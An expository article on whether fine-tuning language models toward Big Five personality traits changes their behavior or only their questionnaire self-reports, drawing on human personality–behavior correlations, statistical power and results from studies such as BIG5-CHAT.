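# Whether trait fine-tuning changes a language model's behavior or only its self-description

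## What trait fine-tuning is, and what counts as behavior

Trait fine-tuning is further training that changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model expresses a chosen personality trait or profile. Its proposed uses include tutoring programs, companion robots and simulations with many characters. To check whether the training worked, researchers usually give the model a personality questionnaire written for people.

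Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, trained Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on dialogues in which one speaker talks like a highly agreeable person. The trained model then averaged 5.0 out of 5 for agreeableness on a questionnaire, so it must have scored at or near the top on almost every item, including "is considerate and kind to almost everyone". The same model could also be given 100 points to split with another player, who can refuse the split and leave both with nothing. Whether it would offer 50 points or 10 is a separate fact about the model that can't be settled by a questionnaire score.

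The 5.0 reflects both training and prompting, because Li and colleagues also named the trait and its level in the instructions when they tested the trained models. The untrained model already averaged 4.6, and a plain instruction to be agreeable raised that to 4.9 without any training.

### Traits and inventories

The Big Five is the set of traits personality researchers use most. Openness covers curiosity and originality, conscientiousness covers making plans and following through, extraversion covers energy and sociability, agreeableness covers cooperation and politeness, and neuroticism covers emotional instability and worry. A person or a model can score anywhere from low to high on each trait.

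An inventory is a standard questionnaire that measures such traits on a rating scale. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, each completing the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". The IPIP-NEO, also common in this literature, has 120-item and 300-item versions. Inventory answers are one form of self-report, which is any output in which a model describes itself, whether with a number or in its own words. In an observer rating, a person or another model scores the trait based on the model's text or a conversation with it.

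Some questionnaire statements deliberately describe the opposite of the trait they measure. The scoring key in Palacký University Olomouc's *Big Five Inventory* lists nine statements for agreeableness and marks four for reversal, including "tends to find fault with others". For these the scorer flips the scale, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. Reversal exposes respondents who agree with everything, because someone who marks 5 on all nine statements averages about 3.2, not 5. Language models also tend to agree regardless of the statement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) subtracted the flipped scores on reversed items from the scores on ordinary ones and found a gap near zero in people, 0.6 points in GPT-4 and 1.5 in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Newer models have the same problem. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models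 are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the two kinds of item in 56 models and attributed the apparent consistency of their answers to response habits of this sort, not to traits.

### Training, prompting and steering

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make a set of example answers more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over all the tokens in the examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the starting model to keep the new one from drifting too far. For trait training, the two replies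 can come from opposite ends of one trait.

Researchers commonly run both methods through low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves an original weight matrix W frozen and adds a learned correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapter training still counts as trait fine-tuning because the correction changes the weights the model runs on.

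Two other techniques work without changing the model's weights. Persona prompting describes a personality in the model's instructions, sometimes with a few sample answers. Activation steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + βv/‖v‖, where v is a direction associated with the trait and β sets the size of the shift. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations on texts that show the trait and subtract the average on texts that do not.

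These methods are likely to produce different results because they act on the model in different ways. A persona prompt is still in the model's input when it answers an inventory item, and connecting "you are agreeable" with "is considerate and kind" takes little more than reading comprehension. Fine-tuning leaves no such text in the input, so any effect on a questionnaire or a game has to come through weights that were trained on other material. A steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction at every token, whatever the task.

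Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, found such differences when they compared the methods on four open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They induced high and low extraversion and measured it with a questionnaire, open-ended answers to everyday situations, and a classifier that infers traits from writing. Among the prompts, those with sample answers produced the widest gap between high and low extraversion, though nearly all the answers to the situations received the most extreme score. SFT and DPO did well on the questionnaire but fell behind on the other two tests. Steering in a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two tests, while steering in every layer worsened the questionnaire results.

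One method can also override another. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. Some comparisons also use different models for different methods. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered 50 behaviors, but ran steering and fine-tuning mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and used the much more capable GPT-4 as the prompting baseline, so the choice of model may explain part of any difference between prompting and the other two methods. A persona prompt's failure to change behavior is a reason to test trained models, but it doesn't show how they behave.

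### Why "behavior" is a disputed word

Psychologists had this argument about people first. In *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007) reviewed 38 studies in an issue of a leading journal of personality and social psychology. None observed behavior directly, apart from a borderline case in which participants picked an interviewer from photographs. The rest collected ratings, by pencil or keystroke. In the previous issue, they found two studies that did observe behavior. One measured moves in a negotiation, and the other filmed couples in a disagreement and coded what they did, which was mostly talk. They therefore accepted that speech could count as behavior, but not when people were describing themselves or answering questions about imagined situations.

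That distinction is useful for a system that outputs only text, though not everyone will accept it. One could object that answering 5 on a questionnaire and offering 10 points in a game are the same kind of event, a probable token in context, and that the word "behavior" implies a contrast that only makes sense for creatures with bodies. One could also object that the model gains nothing from the points, so every game is a hypothetical scenario.

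The second objection is harder to answer, and it does blur the border between a game and a story about a game. Still, an offer closes or loses a deal, and a command to a software tool can delete a file, which changes what the model receives next. Marking an answer on an inventory has no such effect. A user whose automated agent concedes too much in a negotiation also loses real money, whatever the points mean to the model. A behavioral task can therefore be defined, without reference to bodies or motives, as a test scored on what the model chooses or produces rather than on how it describes itself.

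Jetten and Haslam, in *Not by Behaviour Alone*, warn against the opposite mistake of overvaluing behavior, which "hardly ever speaks for itself". The warning applies well to language models. One choice in one game is weak evidence of a trait, because an offer of 10 points might reflect selfishness, a misreading of the rules or an arithmetic error, and an even split might simply repeat the many published discussions of such games.

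### A scale of outcomes

Tests of a trained model vary in how closely they resemble the questionnaire. The table lists five kinds, from most to least similar, with an invented example of each for agreeableness.

| Outcome | Example | What the researcher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory item | "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" | A mark from 1 to 5 |
| Hypothetical choice | A colleague wants help the night before your own deadline. What would you do? | The option the model picks or describes |
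| Style of free text | A reply to a stranger's complaint | Warmth, politeness, choice of words |
| Choice in an interaction with consequences | Splitting 100 points with a player who can refuse | The offer, and any concession after a refusal |
| Action in a longer task | Handling customer requests over dozens of steps with software tools | What the model does at each step |

Self-reports can disagree even with measures near the top of this table. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, which are about as close to self-report as another measure can be, yet the self-reports of 25 models often failed to predict how the models ranked in the scenarios. Some mismatches are reasonable. For example, a model may report that it gives weight to other people's views and still sensibly advise against deferring to a view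 that would do harm. For free text, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a new questionnaire about habits specific to chatbots, such as needless disclaimers, and compared the answers with human ratings of 2,500 writing samples. The average correlation was 0.09, with verbosity a partial exception at 0.40.

Laboratory tasks converted to text can be hard to classify as behavior or self-description. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of the Columbia Card Task, in which a language model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing rewards from good cards against penalties from bad ones. The text version keeps the structure of the choice, but the model's answer may have no consequences.

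Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analyzed 27,803 records of 80 models working on tasks such as software engineering, tool use and research. They labeled what each model did at every step and extracted six factors. One of these, which they call "planful", is high when a model states its next move at almost every step. It correlated with self-reported conscientiousness at only 0.12, compared with the roughly 0.30 they cite for matched traits and behaviors in people. However, four of the six factors describe wording rather than action, so a study that uses long tasks can still end up measuring style.

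### The four possible results of training

A test could compare three copies of one model: one trained toward high agreeableness, one trained toward low agreeableness, and the original without trait fine-tuning. Each would fill in the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and play the bargaining game. The training could change the model's BFI answers, its offers in the game, both, or neither.

If fine-tuning changes both self-description and behavior, the three copies rank in the same order on the inventory and in the game, and the copy that reports the most agreeableness makes the most generous offers. The two tests need separate sessions because a self-report that remains in the conversation can influence the choice that follows it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this priming from a stable state of the model that shapes both answers, and only the stable state would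 support a claim about a trait.

If only the self-report changes, the inventory scores separate while the offers overlap. Han and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 12 models, using persona prompts rather than training. Self-reported agreeableness easily distinguished runs with an agreeable persona from default runs, with regression coefficients of roughly 3.6 to 4.4 across three styles of prompt. Sycophancy, measured as switching one's answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees, gave coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. Most were weak, though at least one was statistically significant. Sycophancy may be a poor test of agreeableness, however, since a kind person can keep their view when someone disagrees.

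Behavior can also change without the self-report. In that case, the three copies would make different offers but give much the same answers on the inventory. Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide a partial example in their work on emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Under one steering vector, 72.7% of the model's open-ended answers carried the intended emotion, but the model picked that emotion from a list as its own current state only 1.7% of the time. With SFT, the figures were 73.5% and 46.7%. The example is only partial because an emotion is not a trait, and because the open-ended answers included free descriptions of the model's feelings. Still, it shows that a model can express an emotion in open-ended text far more often than it reports that emotion on a multiple-choice question.

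Flat results on both tests suggest that the training failed, or that the scale had no room left. A model that starts at 4.6 out of 5 can rise by 0.4 at most. The copy trained toward low agreeableness matters because the scale's upper limit can't hide a drop. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that copy's score fell to 1.6 under SFT.

Much of the published evidence concerns predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts behavior measured separately. Zhao and colleagues and Contreras compared different models as released and asked whether those with higher self-reported trait scores also behaved accordingly. Such a comparison can show a self-report–behavior gap, a difference between the trait a model reports and the trait its behavior shows, even if training would shift both measures within any single model. Finding out what training does requires comparing the same model before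 and after training.

### Why either one could move alone

The training objective contains no term for personality. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dialogues rewards the model for assigning higher probability to the words in the example dialogues, which mostly teach a manner of speaking, such as giving thanks, reassuring, and softening disagreement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred reply from the rejected one. If the agreeable and disagreeable replies differ in tone but not in what each side concedes, the data doesn't teach the model how much to offer. A model could fully satisfy either objective and still warmly propose a 90–10 split in its own favor.

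Training on questionnaire answers is narrower still. It teaches the model to produce a high number after "is considerate" and a low one after "is sometimes rude". A small change to the weights that links trait words to digits would be enough to produce these answers, and it would not necessarily affect the model's behavior when the input describes a game.

Fine-tuning might also change a model's behavior without changing its self-description. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) suggest that a fine-tuned model asked a general question about itself tends to repeat stock assistant claims from earlier training, such as "I am helpful and harmless", and that learning a new behavior may not displace them. They present this as the intuition behind their method, which they tested on behaviors that appear only under special triggers. A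 broader comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Models' reports about themselves correlated with their measured behavior at 0.04 on average, while the average behavior of other models predicted it at 0.53.

Training a model on one kind of output could still change the others, because speaking, rating and choosing all use the same weights. Many researchers also think that models encode traits as directions in their internal activations. If training on polite dialogue shifts a general direction for agreeableness, and that direction also affects ratings and offers, all three would change even though the examples covered only dialogue. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on examples of a policy, with no description of it, could state the policy when asked. How far the effects of training spread depends on the model, the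 data and the trait, so it cannot be predicted from the training objective alone.

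## How personality predicts behavior in people

In people, the Big Five traits mostly have small correlations with word use and with choices in games. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two measures have no linear relation. "Small" here follows the convention used by Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, in which 0.05 is very small, 0.10 small, 0.20 moderate and 0.30 large. If a model trained for high agreeableness makes the same offer in a bargaining game as it did before training, whether that counts against the training depends on how much more an agreeable person would offer. Research on people suggests only a little more.

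### Word use

Researchers usually look for personality in writing by counting words. The most widely used program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), uses word lists that human judges compiled for categories such as family, affect and articles. The 2007 version has 64 categories (*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*). A writer's score for a category is the share of their words that belong to it.

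In *Linguistic styles*, Pennebaker and King (1999) first tested whether people have stable habits in how they use language. They analyzed diaries by 15 inpatients in treatment for substance abuse, writing assignments by 35 students and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists, and found good consistency on more than 36 dimensions of language. In essays by 838 students, the best 15 dimensions formed four factors, which reappeared in texts by another 381. But they described the effects as modest when they compared writing with Big Five self-reports from more than 1,200 students.

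Much longer texts give similar results. One study used 694 blogs averaging about 115,000 words, and most of the bloggers completed a Big Five questionnaire. Agreeable bloggers used fewer anger words (r = −0.23) and more words about family (0.19), while those high in neuroticism used more anxiety words (0.17). Random measurement error explains little of why these correlations are small, because scores from two random halves of each blog correlated at 0.81 for the average word category. The blogs showed 15 of the 30 links that Pennebaker and King had reported.

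Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people. The strongest correlations between self-reported traits and word categories ranged from 0.08 to 0.14, and 52 categories together explained about 5% of the variation in a trait. Correlations were mostly stronger for longer texts and for traits rated by observers instead of the writers. If a reader can always tell a model trained for high agreeableness from one trained for low, the two models differ far more in style than agreeable and disagreeable people usually do.

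### Giving, cooperation and bargaining

In an economic game, players divide or invest money under fixed rules. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies of six games. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the bargaining game described earlier, the other player can refuse the split. In the trust game, the money one player sends grows before it reaches the recipient, who decides how much to return. The other three, including the prisoner's dilemma, are social dilemmas, in which cooperating raises the group's total but costs the cooperator money.

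Across all six games, agreeableness correlated with prosocial choices at 0.12 and openness at 0.07. Conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism correlated at about zero, each based on more than 22,000 people. These figures are corrected for random measurement error, and the uncorrected figure for agreeableness is 0.10. The true correlation for agreeableness varies between studies, and Thielmann and colleagues' prediction interval for a new study runs from 0.02 to 0.21. A smaller meta-analysis by Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), also titled *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, covered 15 experiments with nearly 2,500 observations and likewise found positive links for agreeableness and openness.

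The table lists the main figures. Those for words come from the blogs, and those for games are Thielmann and colleagues' corrected correlations.

| Trait | Behavior | Direction | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger words | Fewer | −0.23 |
| Agreeableness | Swear words | Fewer | −0.21 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety words | More | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | Words about friends | More | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement words | More | 0.14 |
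| Openness | Articles such as "the" | More | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | Giving in the dictator game | More | 0.16 |
| Agreeableness | Returning money in the trust game | More | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | Offers in the ultimatum game | Higher | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | Accepting offers in the ultimatum game | More often | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation in social dilemmas | More | 0.07 |
| Openness | Prosocial choices, all games | More | 0.07 |
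| Conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism | Prosocial choices, all games | None | About 0 |

Two traits outside the Big Five predict these choices better. Honesty-humility, the sixth trait in a rival personality model called HEXACO, covers fairness and reluctance to exploit others, and it correlated at 0.20 across the games. Social value orientation, a preference for how to divide resources with another person, correlated at 0.26. Researchers measure it with hypothetical splits of money, which resemble the games, and Thielmann and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to that resemblance. Anyone training a model to be generous might do better to target honesty-humility than agreeableness.

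Agreeableness could affect cooperation more in repeated games, since players can reward or punish one another. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, cite a 2014 experiment by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Thielmann and colleagues pooled results from 26 samples that played social dilemmas once and 16 that played repeatedly, and found no significant difference in how well Big Five agreeableness predicted cooperation. HEXACO agreeableness, which puts more weight on forgiveness, predicted cooperation better in repeated games, but only four samples had tested it in those games.

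The same meta-analysis helps answer the objection that a model gains nothing from the points it wins. Leon and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Lönnqvist and others in which personality predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when players could earn real money. If that held generally, hypothetical games would be a poor test of any trait. But Thielmann and colleagues found that, in people, the correlations between traits and choices were nearly identical in hypothetical and paid games for almost every trait, including all of the Big Five. For agreeableness they had 24 hypothetical samples and 87 paid ones, so one experiment with the opposite result is weak evidence.

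How well agreeableness predicts cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. An index called K describes the conflict between players by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. In Haesevoets and colleagues' example, mutual cooperation pays $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing, so K is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0), or 0.33. Agreeableness predicted cooperation better when K was low, where cooperating is costly and defecting is tempting. A game that makes cooperation easy is a weak test of a model's agreeableness, because disagreeable players will often cooperate too.

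The ultimatum game is a simplified negotiation that leaves out the rounds of talk and counteroffers found in real ones. Barry and Friedman (1998) reported that agreeableness and extraversion were liabilities when two people haggled over a single price. A meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) later challenged the common view that individual differences hardly matter in negotiation. If a trained model follows the human pattern, making it more agreeable should lead to worse deals for whoever it represents.

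### The small-correlation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that questionnaire scores rarely correlate above about 0.30 with behavior in a particular setting. A correlation of 0.30 explains 9% of the variation in behavior (r² = 0.09). Mischel concluded that broad traits predict specific acts poorly, and that psychologists should pay more attention to situations and to how each person interprets them. The figures above are all below 0.30, which is consistent with his claim.

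Seymour Epstein's reply, published in 1979, concerned measurement. A single act is like a one-question exam, because mood, distraction and chance affect it as much as any lasting tendency. Averaging over many occasions cancels much of that noise. If a trait correlates at r with behavior in one situation, and behaviors in any two situations correlate at c, then its correlation with the average over k situations is

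r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

Haesevoets and colleagues measured how much correlations between behaviors rise when several measurements are pooled. They had 178 Belgian students play eight one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, each against a new partner and without feedback. They also collected twelve measures of everyday prosocial behavior, such as volunteering and recycling. A single game correlated with a single everyday behavior at 0.11 on average. Pooling the eight games raised this to 0.17, and pooling the everyday behaviors as well raised it to 0.28. Nearly all the everyday behaviors were self-reported, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of pooling than of how people act outside the laboratory.

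Pooling helped much less in the other two games. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, it raised the correlation with the pooled everyday behaviors only from about 0.25 to 0.28. By the formula, pooling helps less when the individual choices are already highly correlated with each other. The reliability scores for the pooled games imply that any two public goods choices correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.33 for two prisoner's dilemma choices, so eight public goods choices added little information beyond the first. In the commons dilemma, where players draw on a shared resource, the correlation was only 0.12 even after pooling, so pooling can't produce a strong correlation when the underlying link is weak.

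William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. An introvert is sometimes talkative and an extravert sometimes quiet. A person's behavior varies widely within a week, but their average stays fairly stable. On this view, a trait shows in the center of the distribution, so a single act reveals little about it. The same reasoning favors sampling the choices of two trained copies of a model many times and comparing the whole distributions.

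Situations also determine which traits can affect behavior. Thielmann and colleagues listed four features that let a trait affect prosocial choices: a chance to exploit someone, a chance to reciprocate, a conflict between short-term and long-term interests, and dependence on what others might do. Of the 33 traits conceptually linked to at least one of these features, 27 correlated significantly with behavior, compared with 3 of the other 18. The chance to exploit someone mattered most. Honesty-humility correlated at 0.26 with giving in the dictator game, where the other player is powerless, but at 0.02 with accepting offers in the ultimatum game, where the responder has no one to exploit.

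Small effects can also add up over a lifetime. *The Power of Personality*, a 2007 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues, found that personality predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment about as well as intelligence and socioeconomic status did. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality*, reports a synthesis of 54 meta-analyses, with more than 550,000 participants, that found a robust association between the Big Five and performance at work and in education. Those outcomes reflect years of decisions. A model's closest equivalent is a task with hundreds of steps, where a small bias at each step could matter even if no single choice revealed it.

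### A worked example

A correlation of 0.20 between a trait and a behavior would be higher than the figure for agreeableness in any of the games. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the trait and the behavior are both measured in SDs from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of the behavior at that correlation is 0.20 times the trait score. People 1 SD above and 1 SD below average on the trait are 2 SD apart, so the predicted difference in their behavior is 2 × 0.20, or 0.4 SD.

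Suppose offers in a 100-point bargaining game average 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The predicted offer is 42 for the agreeable person and 38 for the disagreeable person. Individual offers vary so much around these predictions that, if they follow a bell curve, the agreeable person makes the higher offer only about 61% of the time.

An effect this small takes a large sample to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists, the required number of cases is approximately

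n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3,

where atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For r = 0.20, that comes to 194 independent people. A correlation of 0.12, the overall figure for agreeableness in games, requires about 540, and the 0.08 for ultimatum offers more than 1,200.

Averaging each person's behavior over ten situations reduces the number of people a study needs. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between the same person's behavior in different games at around 0.40. With c = 0.40 and k = 10, the aggregation formula raises the correlation between trait and behavior from 0.20 to 0.29, and the required sample falls from 194 people to about 88. If the ten situations were slight rewordings of one another, with c = 0.75, the correlation would reach only 0.23. Even an unlimited number of situations with c = 0.40 could raise it no higher than 0.32.

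Many comparisons between language models include too few models to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20. If each model counts as one independent case, the chance of detecting it is about 9% with 12 models, 16% with 25, and 43% with 80. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 for "planful" behavior. Even if they used all 80 of their models to calculate it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.33, which includes both zero and the human figure of roughly 0.30.

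### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Correlations between personality and behavior in humans come from comparing different people. If agreeable people give slightly more in the dictator game, their upbringing might explain both the giving and the agreeableness, and making one person more agreeable might not change how much they give. Training is an intervention, and comparing two copies of one model avoids much of this problem because the copies were identical before training. The comparison shows an effect of the training data, though not necessarily of the trait. For example, dialogues between agreeable speakers may contain more concessions, and a model could learn to concede directly from those examples.

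The change is also larger than the difference between all but a few pairs of people. If people's agreeableness scores had an SD of 0.7, Li and colleagues' high and low copies, at 5.0 and 1.6, would be almost 5 SD apart. With that gap, the human correlation of 0.08 for ultimatum offers predicts a difference of about 0.4 SD, or 4 points if offers have an SD of 10. The same calculation predicts a difference of nearly 0.8 SD for giving in the dictator game. These are rough expectations at best, because nobody has checked that the human relation stays linear so far from the average.

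Most ordinary released models have had similar training as helpful assistants and describe themselves in similar terms. Their trait scores therefore fall within a narrow range, which shrinks the correlation between those scores and behavior. Halving the spread of scores would reduce a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.10, even if the trait's effect on behavior stayed the same.

Repeated answers from one model can't be treated as answers from independent people. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a game and runs each version 20 times. If answers to the same version correlate at 0.5, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that trained model responds to these ten versions, but they can't show whether the result would hold with other wordings or after a second training run on the same data. A claim about a training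 method needs several training runs, preferably on more than one base model.

Han and colleagues tested whether traits predict behavior in language models as they do in people. They took the expected direction of each trait's effect on each task from the psychological literature, which links higher extraversion, for example, to more risk-taking. They ran each of 12 models 27 times per condition, using three prompts, three temperature settings (which control randomness in the output) and three repetitions, and fitted a separate regression for each model. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

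Perfect agreement would be too strict a target, since samples of people often miss it too. If the true correlation is 0.10, a sample of 27 people will show the right sign only about 69% of the time. Among statistically significant results, however, the sign would be right about 90% of the time, so 52% is well below the human pattern. The comparison is also weak because differences in self-reported agreeableness within one model come from the prompt, the temperature and chance. This is closer to questioning one person 27 times in different moods than to testing 27 people, and human trait correlations don't clearly predict the result.

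Effect sizes in SD units can also mislead. In a human study, the SD measures how much people differ from one another, but for a model it measures how much answers vary from run to run, which can be close to zero. A copy that offers 50 points in nearly every run could therefore differ by several SD from one that offers 49. Reporting the difference in points avoids this problem, and dividing that difference by the SD of human offers allows a direct comparison with people.

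### When a missing human correlate counts against a trained trait

The strongest evidence that training failed to produce a trait comes from a behavior reliably linked to that trait in people, tested in a situation where the trait can affect it. For agreeableness, giving in the dictator game is such a behavior. Suppose the copies of a model trained to be high and low in agreeableness score far apart on the questionnaire but give the same amount across many different versions of the game. That is evidence that the training method did not produce agreeableness in the human sense. The versions have to leave room for giving to rise or fall. If both copies always split the money evenly, a larger sum or a recipient with a weaker claim could show whether they differ.

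The sample must also be large enough for a null result to rule out the expected effect. Suppose the expected difference between two copies is 0.4 SD and the observed difference is zero. With 100 independent games per copy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 SD on either side of zero, which excludes the expected difference. With 20 games per copy, it extends about 0.62 SD, so the expected difference is still within the interval.

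In people, extraversion doesn't predict giving in the dictator game, and conscientiousness doesn't predict cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. So if a model trained to be more extraverted gives no more than before, or one trained to be more conscientious cooperates no more often, that isn't evidence against the trained trait. If extraversion training did make a model much more generous, its behavior would have changed, but the human evidence would give no reason to attribute the change to extraversion. The training dialogues would be a better place to look for the cause.

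The human standard also matters less when someone trains a model for a particular job. A company that wants its customer service model to offer refunds more readily needs to know how much refunds increased, if at all. If agreeableness training leaves them unchanged, it has failed, even though agreeable people might differ from others by only a few percentage points. If refunds triple, the training has changed behavior far more than the human correlations would predict, and the model may be offering too many refunds.

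## Questionnaire scores after trait training

Trait training can move a model's questionnaire scores across most of the scale, but in a large model a one-line instruction moves them almost as far. Researchers have also usually told trained models which trait to show during the questionnaire, so it's hard to attribute the scores to the training. Small trained models nearly always miss the target when it is a full Big Five profile instead of a single trait.

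### An early attempt with GPT-2

Researchers tried to train traits into language models before the models could fill in a questionnaire. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues a text but doesn't follow instructions. The researchers gave it 50 questionnaire statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", and had it continue each one 30 times. A second model turned the continuations into trait scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on answers people had written to questions about how they would act in various situations, using only answers rated above 4 on the target trait.

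Training GPT-2 on agreeable answers lowered its agreeableness score slightly, from 3.41 to 3.33, and raised its scores on the other four traits. Openness rose most, from 2.97 to 3.42. Across all five runs, one for each trait, openness rose, agreeableness fell, and the target trait never changed the most. GPT-2 may have learned a style shared by the five training sets more than the traits themselves. The pattern could also be due to chance, since all five runs share a single "before" measurement, and an error in it would produce the same pattern in every run.

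Researchers can't tell from the target trait's score alone whether training also shifted the other traits. They would have to score all five traits in every trained copy and, ideally, also train a copy on text in the same style that expresses no particular trait.

### How Li and colleagues made their dialogues

Li and colleagues wanted training data based on how people with different traits write, because most persona prompts come from questionnaires. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with Big Five scores for its author. For each of the five traits, they labeled the top third of scores "high" and the bottom third "low", and trained a small "expert" model, a copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, to complete posts at either level.

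The experts then influenced a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, as it wrote dialogue. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues added the two models' logits, with half weight on the expert:

z_combined = z_base + 0.5 × z_expert.

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so each token's combined probability is proportional to p_base × √p_expert. Suppose the large model gives "appreciate" a probability of 0.50 and "doubt" 0.20, while the expert for low agreeableness gives them 0.04 and 0.49. The products are 0.50 × √0.04 = 0.10 and 0.20 × √0.49 = 0.14, so "doubt" becomes the more likely word. The large model keeps the sentence fluent, while the expert shifts which of the plausible words is most likely.

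The situations came from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 scenarios, kept the first speaker's line, and generated ten replies to each, one for the high level and one for the low level of every trait, which made 100,000 short dialogues. In one, Sharif asks a friend he has just helped how they're feeling. The highly agreeable friend thanks him at length, the disagreeable one answers "Save it, Sharif", and the introverted one wants to go and rest. The replies differ in attitude and tone, but no one has to divide money or make a choice that requires a sacrifice.

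Two graduate students compared 200 of these replies with replies the same 70B model gave when a prompt simply named the trait. They judged that the 200 replies expressed the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%, with similar results for realism. Neither student was a psychologist, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

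Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer traits from Facebook posts, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on posts held back from training. That is surprisingly high, because word use and personality are only weakly related in people. When they trained the same kind of classifier on student essays labeled with questionnaire scores, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Facebook labels may follow the wording of the posts more closely than questionnaire scores normally do. If so, the dialogues could teach a more stereotyped version of each trait than people's writing contains.

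### Scores on two inventories

Li and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA-3-Instruct on the dialogues, using adapters for both SFT and DPO. In DPO, the rejected reply answered the same line but came from the opposite end of the same trait. They then gave the models the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO, five times each.

The table shows results for the 70B model, averaged over the five traits. "High" and "low" are the average scores when the target was a high or low level of the trait.

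| Method | BFI high | BFI low | IPIP-NEO high | IPIP-NEO low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: ten sample replies | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Prompt: plain instruction | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Prompt: description written by GPT-4o | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Prompt: list of adjectives | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| SFT, with the trait named | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| DPO, with the trait named | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
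| SFT, with ten sample replies | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| DPO, with ten sample replies | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

On the IPIP-NEO, the gap between high and low trait scores after DPO was 3.7 points out of a possible 4. The gap was 3.5 with the plain instruction, "You are a person with" a high or low level of the trait, and 3.3 with the description written by GPT-4o. The list of adjectives produced the same gap as DPO. On the BFI, it produced a larger gap than either training method, with scores spanning the entire scale.

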